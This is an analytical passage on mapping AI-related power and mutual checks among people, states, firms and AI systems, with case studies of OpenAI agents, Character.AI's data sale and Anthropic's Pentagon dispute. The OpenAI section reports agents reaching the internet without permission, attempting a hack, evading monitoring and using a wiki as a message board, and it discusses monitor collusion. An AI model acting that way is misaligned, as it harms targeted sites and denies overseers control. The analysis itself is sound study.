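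Shevlane and Dafoe explicitly leave out structural power and acknowledge that critics may also object to the omission of ideology. They add that doing the tasks well isn't enough without background resources such as money or legal authority, so wider access to AI won't necessarily spread power. An advice centre could rent the same model as the ministry and use it to write excellent appeals, but it would lack the legal authority to grant them.

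Stead and Hobbs use economic, political, military and epistemic power, which is close to Mann's original four. They describe each kind from the perspective of those who lose it. Their economic examples include people losing income from work, and governments having to accept terms from whoever controls AI services they can't do without. An analyst taking this approach would ask what claimants can no longer do, such as talk to the person deciding their claim, which the company's revenue wouldn't show.

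They also treat technological dependency as a way for power to become hard to reverse, rather than as another kind of power. This distinction is helpful at the ministry, where the departure of the trained caseworkers strengthens the company but isn't a power that anyone holds, so it doesn't fit anywhere in the five-kind grid. However, Stead and Hobbs group facts with ideology, which would put the company's secret error figures under the same heading as the minister's speeches about waste. These need different remedies, because an auditor can publish the figures but somebody has to argue with the speeches.

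### Does epistemic power come first?

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call epistemic power "upstream" of other kinds of power. In their account, data and knowledge bring economic advantage through market intelligence, influence policy through the selection of evidence, and guide weapons to targets. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) gives a reason to expect this influence to grow. If AI assistants become people's general interface to digital technology, they will "select, distil, and narrate information", and there is no neutral way to do this.

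The ministry's case offers some support. The company knows how long the backlog would become without its system, so it can set the renewal price just below the price at which the ministry would leave. The company also supplies the statistics that officials use when they revise the rules.

But in this office, law is at least as basic a source of power as knowledge, because the company has this data through other people's authority. Claimants send in their medical letters because the ministry can refuse those who don't, and the company sees the letters because a contract allows it to. A clause requiring monthly error figures would remove much of the company's advantage.

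Mann offers modern science as a larger counterexample. He argues that it has produced great techniques of power, but usually in the service of others. Scientists made nuclear power possible, but economic, political and military leaders controlled it. He concludes that science has very little power over people in its own right, and more generally that no single source of power can determine the shape of a society. The comparison isn't perfect, because Mann's scientists rarely try to command anyone, while a company that owns a model can keep its knowledge private and charge for the results.

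Knowledge probably strengthens other kinds of power when its holder can both withhold it and act on it. An analyst can test this in a particular case. For example, the ministry could obtain the company's data before the renewal talks and see whether the price falls. If the price stays high because there is still nobody else to decide the claims, the lack of staff mattered more than the lack of data.

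### The same fact in two cells

Calling one kind of power upstream of the others also makes it tempting to enter the same fact several times. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, for example, list the police in their full grid under both the state's authoritative and physical powers, and education under both epistemic and narrative power. Their table of definitions describes narrative power as the ability to shape "knowledge", among other things, which is hard to tell apart from deciding what counts as fact. They also class the curation of information as an epistemic capability of AI in one place and as narrative power in another.

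The company's ability to switch the system off, which is the most important fact in the ministry's case, has the same problem. It is economic power if switching the system off counts as withholding a resource, and physical power if the servers count as critical infrastructure.

Careful analysts could classify the same research on persuasion under different kinds of power, or under none. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) attributes AI's advantage to the large volume of information it delivers in a conversation. Some models were more accurate on average than the humans, and others were far less accurate. One analyst could record this result under epistemic power, because the AI supplies what people take to be facts. Another could choose narrative power, because people change their minds. A follower of Barnett and Duvall might not record it at all, since Barnett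 and Duvall don't count free persuasion as power.

A good list should lead two analysts to put the same fact in the same cell. The ministry could test this by asking two people to sort the same forty facts about the case independently. Suppose they agree on thirty. Some of that agreement will be luck, especially if most of the facts are about money. If sorting at random in the same proportions would have produced ten agreements, the analysts achieved twenty of the thirty that were possible beyond luck, which is a Cohen's kappa of about 0.67. The ten disagreements are more useful than the score. If seven of them are between epistemic and narrative power, the list needs a clearer rule for distinguishing them.

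Three rules would settle most of the cases above. They are this reference's own.

- **Sort acts, not institutions.** If a claimant opens the door because she accepts an officer's right to enter, the officer has used authority. If officers break it down, they have used physical power. In doubtful cases, the analyst can ask whether she would have obeyed an unarmed official with the same papers.
- **Separate the facts from what people make of them.** An act that changes which claims people can find or accept as fact is epistemic. One that leaves those alone and changes their meaning is narrative. The company uses epistemic power when it hides its error rate, and narrative power when it publishes the rate and calls it world-leading. An AI that persuades by supplying new information goes under epistemic power, whether or not the information is true.
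- **Enter each fact once, and draw its consequences as arrows.** The switch-off is economic, because it works by withholding a service. If it also weakens the minister's authority, that is an arrow to another cell until someone finds separate evidence of it.

An analyst can check a finished grid for double counting by removing one fact and seeing how many cells lose their support. If removing one contract leaves three cells unsupported, that contract looks in the grid like power gathering across three kinds, which would badly mislead anyone judging whether the concentration is dangerous.

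Agreement alone doesn't make a list good, since two analysts with only one category would always agree. Barnett and Duvall want the categories of a taxonomy to be exhaustive as well as mutually exclusive. The cards can also help test whether a list is exhaustive, if the analysts keep a separate pile for facts that don't fit anywhere. At the ministry, that pile would include the doctors' identical letters, the claimants' one-sided duty to disclose and the departed caseworkers. A few such cards are tolerable, but if the same ones turn up in many offices, the list probably needs another kind of power. *Global Powers* has already extended one such list, taking Mann's four sources to six.

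## Mapping who can check whom

A grid of actors and kinds of power shows what the company, the ministry and the claimants could each use, but not whether any of them can stop another. An analyst therefore takes the actors two at a time and writes down what each can do to limit the other. People, states, firms and AI systems make six pairs, and each pair has two directions, so there are twelve relations to fill in.

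Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues give examples for all twelve relations, and the table below restates their examples in plainer words. Each entry is a check, something one actor can do to limit another, such as a strike, a ban or a refusal to supply. The actor on the left checks the actor at the top.

| | People | States | Firms | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | – | Vote, protest, disobey, refuse to convict | Buy elsewhere, strike, sue, damage a reputation | Refuse to use them, steer them with prompts, turn them against their purpose |
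| **States** | Police, watch, coerce | – | Regulate, tax, break up monopolies, withhold contracts | Legislate, ban, restrict exports, nationalise, switch off |
| **Firms** | Set prices, design products, decide who can buy, target advertising | Lobby, donate, capture regulators, own the infrastructure that governments run on | – | Build them, own them, choose their training data, limit their capabilities |
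| **AI systems** | Steer choices, wear down attention, make tastes alike, polarise | Outpace regulation, spread misinformation, game official systems | Take over decisions, manipulate prices, displace workers, disrupt markets | – |

The bottom row, which covers AI systems, is weaker than the others. People vote a government out in order to stop it, but most of the AI entries are side effects that restrain nobody in particular. "Displace workers" is listed under firms, but it is the workers who lose their jobs, and the firm has often paid for that result. An analyst who copied the entry would treat a benefit to firms as a limit on them.

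A full cell also proves little by itself. For each check, the analyst should ask whether it exists only on paper, whether anyone has used it, and whether it worked. A check worked if the other side did something it would not otherwise have done, which is Dahl's test again. If a regulator fines a company every year and the company never changes its conduct, the regulator has used its check but the check has not worked.

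Unused checks are the hardest to grade. As Bachrach and Baratz pointed out about the New Haven commission, an unused veto may be worthless, or so strong that nobody provokes it. It helps to ask whether the holder could withstand the consequences of using the check, and whether the other side tries to avoid triggering it. The ministry's right to cancel its contract is weak by both tests.

### AI systems and states

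In July 2026 OpenAI, a leading AI company, disclosed that two of its models were responsible for a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models. In September it disclosed that its agents had also accessed two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and data from the Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, as Huamani and Burke (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*.

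OpenAI said the information was publicly available and found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts and no changes to SEC data or systems. Elliott and Huo (2026) called the access unauthorised in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge*, but also reported the agencies' view that no private data was exposed.

Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a rudimentary hack on a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its website or databases. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at government websites in five states, though it could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

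The agents limited the government very little, so little of this counts as AI checking the state. The SEC can regulate just as well after an agent has read its public pages. According to Huamani and Burke, most of the activity OpenAI had reviewed was routine research, in which agents consulted government sites because they are authoritative sources. An agent that looks up census figures to answer a question is doing what its owner and user want, so under the counting rule the conduct is theirs. The attempted hack is a better candidate for independent action, if nobody asked for it.

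In the other direction, the American government has strong checks on paper, including bans and nationalisation, but the check it reportedly used was letters from members of Congress. The letters partly worked. OpenAI's reply to Representative Casar's first letter revealed security errors, but he called it insufficient because the company had not released the logs he asked for. Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the chief executive on 9 September, expressing "serious alarm" about what he described as a larger campaign by the agents to evade safeguards than the company had disclosed.

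The letters also went to a company, because writing to an AI agent would have been of little use to a senator. Nearly every check in the states' cell under AI likewise works through a firm. A ban binds the firm that runs the model, and a state that wants to switch a model off needs either the firm's cooperation or control of its data centres. A state can therefore check AI only as well as it can check the firm. States and firms have enough moves and countermoves against each other that the pair needs separate treatment.

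That check requires knowing that something has happened, and at first the firm may be the only party that knows. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose one incident from earlier in the year. DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, noted that former officials had warned in August of unintended intrusions into government systems by autonomous agents, but an agency can't learn from such a warning whether an agent has already entered its own systems.

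The Education Department's website did limit an agent directly, though only by withstanding a crude attack. Ordinary computer security isn't in the table, but unlike a ban, it works even when nobody knows who the intruder is.

### AI systems and firms

In the same case, OpenAI's check on its models should have been the easiest entry in the table to fill in. On paper, no actor has a stronger check on any other, because OpenAI built the models, owned them and could shut them down. Many of the agents were in training or evaluation, so OpenAI was also their user.

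Yet a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site and used it as a message board, and Nolan reported that the company kept quiet about this for weeks. Two days later, in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, Nolan reported that outsiders had found more sites than the company had disclosed.

OpenAI later said that, as early as late May, an internal team had noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it wasn't allowed to. For an off switch to be used, somebody has to notice the conduct, recognise what it means, tell a person with authority, and persuade that person to act. The first step seems to have happened in May, and the later ones took much longer.

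The barriers around the agents were also too weak. Casar concluded from OpenAI's reply that the errors included improper sandboxing, meaning a failure to seal off the environment where the agents ran. The sandbox was therefore a check that OpenAI used but was wrong to rely on.

In early May, an analyst would probably have filled in this cell with "can switch the agents off at any time". A drill would have been more informative. The company could plant an agent that breaks a rule, without telling the monitoring team, and time how long someone takes to stop it. If that takes three weeks, the company can prevent harm only from agents that need more than three weeks to cause it.

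Whether the agents checked OpenAI in return depends on what counts as a check. They caused the company embarrassment, a long review and some unfriendly letters, but there is no sign that they were trying to make it do anything. Their evasion of its monitoring is a stronger candidate, because an owner who can't see what a system is doing has less control over it, even if the system isn't trying to influence the owner. The evasion also fits the counting rule best, since OpenAI didn't want it as either owner or user.

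Hugging Face was in a much weaker position than OpenAI because it didn't own the models that attacked it and so couldn't retrain or withdraw them. It had to rely on its own security, publicity and OpenAI's decisions. "Firms" should therefore be two entries here, one for the owner and one for the bystander. Ownership gives a bystander no control over the models, and it gave OpenAI less than one would expect. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues leave AI and firms out of their five examples of pairs that contest a kind of power, perhaps because ownership seems to settle which of the two controls the other.

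OpenAI has since tried to strengthen this check. Gizmodo quoted it as saying it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents. By late September the company had published six reports of concerning behaviour and a framework for disclosing more. This gives outsiders better information, but OpenAI still decides what to report. Blumenthal's letter also cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures, which would make any omissions harder to find.

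### AI systems and people

On Character.AI, people create chatbots with distinct personalities and talk to them. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* describes users who talk with the same characters for weeks or months. According to US attorneys general, the states' senior legal officers, some users, including children, shared personal thoughts with characters posing as a "therapist" or a "physician". These users therefore had the same chatbot as both companion and adviser.

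People's main check on such a system is to stop using it. This is simple in principle, but someone who has confided in a character every night for months may find it hard, and a lonely fourteen-year-old may see no reason to try. Steering the chatbot is easier because users write the characters themselves, which gives them more say over its behaviour than a disability claimant has over the ministry's model. However, steering offers little protection when the user asks for something harmful.

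The check with the clearest result came from the company. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that parents and lawmakers increasingly criticised it over child safety. Some alleged that its chatbots encouraged children to talk about sex and self-harm. In 2025 the company stopped offering open-ended chat to under-eighteens and presented this as a step to improve teenagers' safety. If the criticism prompted this change, people checked the AI by pressuring the firm, much as Congress did with OpenAI.

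Chatbots influence people, but this influence may not be the chatbots' own power. A design that keeps users talking serves the company. A harmful reply that nobody wanted is closer to an ordinary fault, unless the system keeps working towards some result after someone tries to stop it. Most of this cell therefore belongs under firms and people. An analyst who left it under AI would overlook the company, which could change the design.

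Advice is also difficult to analyse because people who follow good advice are not obviously under anyone's power. Suppose claimants whose claims are refused ask a general AI assistant whether to appeal. If it usually tells them that appeals seldom succeed, appeals could fall by a third without the ministry or the company doing anything.

An investigator could show several assistants the same refusal letters and compare their answers with the tribunal's record. Accurate answers would mean that claimants have simply learned something, but if the answers are much too pessimistic, the investigator should find out why. A developer may have made its assistant cautious about legal questions for reasons unrelated to benefits, which would give the developer power over claimants that it may not know it has.

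### Firms and people

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to auction its platform, including the users' chats. According to the Californian attorney general, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the data on offer came from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat was linked to a user's profile, and the data also included internet addresses and the risk scores that the company had given to users it flagged. The company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information.

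This is a harsh test of the checks that people have on firms. Users could leave, but leaving doesn't retrieve the conversations already on the company's servers. They could damage its reputation, but a company that is selling itself off has less reason to care. Bankruptcy generally freezes lawsuits against the company. Users couldn't strike, because they weren't employees. The privacy policy still contained its promise, but that promise wouldn't restrain the company until somebody enforced it.

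State officials tried to do so. In mid-October the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office raised concerns about users' privacy in any sale (*AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). In late November, 42 attorneys general from both parties objected to the plan in the bankruptcy court. They had good reason to worry about who would get the data, because the only disclosed bidder had been formed a day before its selection (Constantin, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*, 2026).

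The auction went ahead, and Character.AI announced in early December that a buyer had won with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. It said users' data would move with the service, but the accounts and data of under-18s would not.

To judge whether such an objection works, an analyst can compare the terms of sale offered before the objection with any the court later approves. If the later terms protect users better, the attorneys general probably deserve some credit, unless the company had already planned the change. The analyst should also check whom the new terms protect. A rule that covered only accounts registered to minors, for example, would miss children who gave a false age.

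Being numerous did little to help the users because they had no way to act together. With two dollars from each American account, they could have raised more than $42 million to bid for their own conversations.

### States and people

The British housing benefit score, though not an AI system, shows how much more easily a state can check people than people can check the state. The Department for Work and Pensions could have claims reviewed all over the country with one instruction.

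People mostly had to challenge decisions one at a time. One single mother's lawyers got her council to pay, but that didn't help the next person on the list. Disclosure may have helped more people, since the department loosened its instructions to councils after the error figures became public. The timing alone doesn't show that the publicity caused the change.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues expect AI to make the imbalance worse in emergencies. Governments have often bypassed normal checks in a crisis, and AI lets them watch and predict people's behaviour faster and on a larger scale. Crisis systems, such as contact-tracing apps or automated benefit denials, may then outlast the crisis and come to look routine. An analyst can test this by listing when each emergency system's legal authority ends. If no end date is set, someone has to win a political argument to remove the system.

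Claimants' main check on the welfare ministry is the appeal. Suppose a thousand refusals lead to a hundred appeals, and forty succeed. The ministry can truthfully say that 40% of appeals succeed, but appeals have reversed only 4% of refusals. To learn how many of the other nine hundred refusals were wrong, the ministry would have to rehear a sample of them. It should also check whether the model keeps refusing identical claims after a successful appeal. If so, appeals protect the individuals who bring them but hardly limit the ministry.

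A column for the date on which someone last used each check helps the analyst see which checks work in practice. The usual mistake at this step is to fill in the cells from statutes and contracts alone. This makes nearly everyone at the ministry look well restrained, because claimants can appeal, caseworkers can overrule the model and the minister can cancel the contract. A blank in the date column doesn't prove that a check is ineffective, but a check that nobody used when there was an obvious occasion for it probably is. If refusals rose by a fifth last spring and caseworkers overruled no more of them than before, their right to overrule deserves a low grade.

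### What pairs leave out

Where the table has dashes, it leaves out rivalry and cooperation among actors of the same kind. For example, a government that could restrict a company's models may hold back if it fears that a rival state will pull ahead, so its check on the company is weaker than it looks in the table.

Firms also influence one another. According to Huamani and Burke, several competing labs made disclosures similar to OpenAI's in the days and weeks after the Hugging Face incident. The labs may have felt pressure from a rival's candour or feared that someone else would find out first. A table of who can check whom has no cell for either motive.

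The dash for AI systems matters most in the OpenAI case. Agents that exchange messages on a public website can share what they have learned, so a firm that has examined each one separately may not know what they can do together. AI systems can also restrain each other, as when a company uses one model to monitor another, but an analyst should ask whether the monitor would report a copy of itself.

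A table of pairs also leaves out alliances. Among four actors, two can combine against a third in twelve ways, as many as there are directed relations. The pressure on OpenAI came partly from one such combination, of outside researchers and members of Congress, who would each look weak in such a table. The researchers could trace what the agents had done but had no official standing to demand answers. The members of Congress had that standing but depended on others for much of the evidence.

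Alliances can also work against the weak. The ministry and the company may disagree over the price, but neither gains from publishing the model's error rate. Claimants who want that figure face opposition from both, even though the table lists the ministry and the company as checks on each other.

An analyst who looked only at firms and people in the Character.AI case would have predicted that the company would sell everything, because its users had no effective check on it. But the attorneys general came to the users' aid by asking the court to stop the company from doing so. They had reason to act because most of them are elected and parents vote. People's check on states therefore somewhat strengthened their check on the firm.

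It is hard to know in advance whether a rescuer will step in, but the analyst can check whether the rescuer would find out in time, have legal standing to intervene, and have a reason to do so. Bankruptcy happens in open court, so the attorneys general had weeks of notice. If the company had quietly licensed the same chats to a data broker while business was good, they might never have found out.

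Help that depends on several parties acting in turn is also less reliable than any single step. For example, users may need an attorney general to act, the attorney general to persuade a court, and the company to obey the court. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, users get help only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

The ministry's claimants have no direct check on the company, so outside help matters a great deal to them. A data protection regulator would have the standing to demand the model's error figures, and a local newspaper would have a reason to print them. Neither is likely to learn of the problem on its own, because each refusal letter goes to only one person. The advice centre that sees fifty of these letters a month has no power over the company, but it may be the only body able to alert the regulator and the newspaper.

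## Following moves and countermoves between states and AI companies

A table of checks lists what a state and an AI company could do to each other, but it doesn't show the sequence of events. When one side uses a check, the other responds, and the response may matter more than the first move. A ban can lead to a court case, and a contract that pleases both sides can give each something to withhold a year later.

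In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) sort these moves into four modes, based on whether the state or the company is acting and whether the action strengthens or weakens the other side. They define power as one side's ability to "influence, constrain, or enable" the other's actions. They think earlier writers were too quick to treat states and AI companies as opponents, since governments also subsidise these companies and get surveillance and military systems from them.

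| Mode | How it can work | Their case study |
|---|---|---|
| A state strengthens firms | Subsidies, lighter rules, priority access to chips and electricity | The Trump administration repealed the previous president's AI order and backed Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure |
| A state weakens firms | Fines, break-ups, bans, compulsory audits | The European Union makes the largest platforms assess their own risks and submit to outside audits, and can fine them up to 6% of annual turnover |
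| A firm strengthens a state | Surveillance, weapons, propaganda, economic growth | The Chinese company DeepSeek censors topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and Chinese surveillance systems use its models |
| A firm weakens a state | Lobbying, threats to relocate, secrecy about how models work | Russia used Meta's platforms to interfere in the 2016 US election |

The Meta case fits its mode badly because Russia ran the campaign, so one state was using a company's platform to weaken another. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they can't tell whether companies like Meta undermine states deliberately or are neutral intermediaries. Stargate also fits awkwardly, because they describe the $500 billion as an intended investment by the US Department of Energy in one place and as led by the private sector in another. If private investors supply the money, the state is giving these firms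 much less than $500 billion.

They also say that their framework leaves out countermeasures, the moves each side makes in response to the other. In their Meta case, the company's platforms carried dissent and independent news to young Russians, and Russia responded by banning Facebook and Instagram in 2022. The two moves would go in separate rows of the table, with nothing to connect them.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

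Countermeasures made up most of a 2026 dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a detailed account of the early history, most of which is undisputed.

At first, each side strengthened the other. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. According to Fried, Anthropic was also the first company of its kind that the government allowed to deploy models on its classified networks.

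Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these restrictions, because once the department had a model on its systems, the company couldn't see what anyone typed into it, alter it or shut it down. The restrictions were therefore a form of authoritative power, which worked only as long as the department accepted that the contract bound it.

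In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI portal, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its restrictions. The pressure was economic, because a larger deployment depended on Anthropic's answer, and it largely succeeded. Anthropic kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance but gave up most of the others. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The department held that the law and the military chain of command should decide such questions, and that no supplier should have a veto.

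In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, making what had been a bargaining position a rule. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned to narrative power by publishing a long essay that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies and by discussing the subject with the *New York Times*.

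The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", said he had many other suppliers, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, the department would label it a supply chain risk, a legal category for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

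Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

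Hegseth's announcement was potentially the most damaging move because it also affected Anthropic's customers. The contract was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. A few hours after the government acted, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, made its own deal with the Pentagon, as Fortune's *Judge* (2026) recounts.

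### Two courts, two answers

On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws. The lawsuits were probably the company's best way to put pressure on the department, but Anthropic had no authority over it and needed the courts, another part of the state, to use theirs.

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the two designations while the case continued. But on 8 April an appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war. MeriTalk reported that, as a result, Anthropic couldn't have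 Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies.

Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, mostly favoured Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the supply chain law. Her main evidence was that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone recording a supply chain concern, and that the memorandum justifying the designation came after Hegseth had announced it. That memorandum cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. Lin also said the department was free to choose another supplier, and she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

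Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected the free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers.

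Much of the disagreement concerns how much power Anthropic had over the department. In March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, told the California court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he dropped this claim and wrote only about the risk from updates. The government later argued that Anthropic might supply a secretly altered new version, and that nobody could be sure of detecting the change. Its lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Fortune. At a hearing in May, one of the appeal judges, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

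Opacity alone can't justify singling out Anthropic, since the department's other suppliers also sell opaque models. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was technically no riskier than the rest, so its case came to depend on trust in the supplier. A version of that argument seems reasonable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. There was also a small precedent for models refusing government work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing in the court's record suggests bad intent.

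But this worry is a better reason for the government to change supplier than for the rest of what it did. A general who doubts that Claude will obey has good reason to stop using it, but that doubt doesn't justify making a company that sells boots to the army stop using Claude to write its advertisements.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's argument that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, reports that seventeen former officials supported the request and warned of a threat to all defence contractors. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted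 that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute was therefore still unresolved in December 2026. The department can exclude Anthropic under one law, while Lin's ruling protects the company's business with civilian agencies and with contractors on unrelated work.

### What the pressure achieved

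By Dahl's test, the ordinary negotiation achieved more than the threats. Negotiation got Anthropic to drop most of its restrictions, which it would presumably have kept otherwise. The ultimatum and the ban didn't get the company to drop the last two, and its refusal and publicity didn't get the department to accept them.

The department had other suppliers to turn to. At the end of August it added Grok and ChatGPT to a portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). By 11 September, more than six months after the president's order, it was preparing to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The court case may explain some of the delay, but the delay suggests that even a very rich customer with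 several alternatives can't leave a supplier quickly.

The four modes don't account for the number of suppliers, but a rival scheme does. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) sorts governments along two axes: how directly they control AI, through regulation and similar means, and how they influence the amount and spread of private power. The second axis explains much of this case. If only one company had made a capable enough model, Hegseth could hardly have threatened to do without it, and compelling the company to supply it would have looked much more attractive.

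The ban may also have influenced companies that weren't its target. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. An analyst would need further evidence to show that any company had changed its conduct, and could look for it by comparing the restrictions that other AI companies asked for in defence contracts before and after 27 February.

### What the four modes explain

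In this dispute the company wanted limits on what the state could do, and the state wanted them removed. This reverses the usual conflict between regulator and industry, in which the state tries to limit a technology and the company wants freedom. An analyst who expected the state to act as a regulator would have trouble describing its demand. Using the four modes, the analyst can describe the department as a customer that one firm was constraining and others were willing to supply.

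The modes also help an analyst notice the friendly period before the dispute. The contract and the clearance strengthened both sides, but also allowed each to hurt the other. The military had come to use Claude in classified work, so Anthropic's refusal mattered. The department's threat mattered partly because so many of Anthropic's customers also did business with the military. An analyst who looked only at hostile acts would start in February and miss how each side gained its leverage.

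The modes, however, cover only an action's effect on the other side, not its effect on whoever takes it. The ban weakened Anthropic, but it also deprived the government of a model that the defence secretary had just called exquisite. Noting both effects would distinguish a sanction that does its user no harm from one that its user can't keep up for long.

### Which part of the state?

On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity work. White House officials discussed working together on it, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. In June, according to Fried, Washington temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models. About four months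 earlier the president had written "We don't need it", but governments normally restrict exports of things they consider valuable.

An entry reading "state weakens firm" records the ban but omits most of this. Under the rule for splitting groups whose members can obstruct one another, the courts clearly need separate entries, because one court blocked the president's order. It is harder to decide whether to separate Hegseth and Michael. Lin found "two separate courses of action" inside the government, but thought it plausible that officials meant to punish Anthropic in public and then make a quiet deal. If so, the threats and the friendly emails were part of one strategy.

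An analyst with access to the drafts could check whether Michael and Hegseth were working together. If Michael's terms became tougher after each public threat, they probably were. If Hegseth rejected wording that Michael had already agreed to, they were working against each other, and the company could try to gain from the split.

Treating "the firm" as a single actor has the same problem. OpenAI took the Pentagon's business within hours, while some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

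One event can also fit two modes. The ban weakened Anthropic and strengthened its competitors. Anthropic's lawsuits resisted the department but also acknowledged the courts' right to decide, and Singh and Reuel count a company's compliance with the state as support for the state's legitimacy. The simplest remedy is to name the specific state body and company in every entry. The list will be longer, but it can include both "the ban weakens Anthropic" and "the ban strengthens OpenAI" without contradiction.

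### A promise and a chip rule

On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeal ruling, AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment. A court cannot enforce a purely moral obligation, so the commitment works through reputation. It is mainly a use of narrative power, because whoever breaks the promise has to explain why.

The commitment could belong to either of the friendly modes. Singh and Reuel treat companies that accept or call for oversight as strengthening the state. But if the promise replaces a law that would have restricted the companies more, the state has strengthened the companies. The ceremony looks the same in both cases, so an analyst could list what each company was already doing in August, then look for something burdensome it did afterwards because of the commitment. The analyst could also watch whether signatories cite the commitment as a reason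 to oppose the bills before Congress.

The other case is a US rule with the force of law. It took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States had already restricted exports of such chips to China. Chinese companies responded by renting time on chips in other countries, and the United States introduced the new rule in response.

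The rule may have a large effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. Moonshot has an interest in the rule, however, and Chinese AI developers have coped with restrictions before. Singh and Reuel point out that DeepSeek matched leading American models in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost, despite the export controls, and that Chinese officials and media celebrated this as proof that the country could do without American technology.

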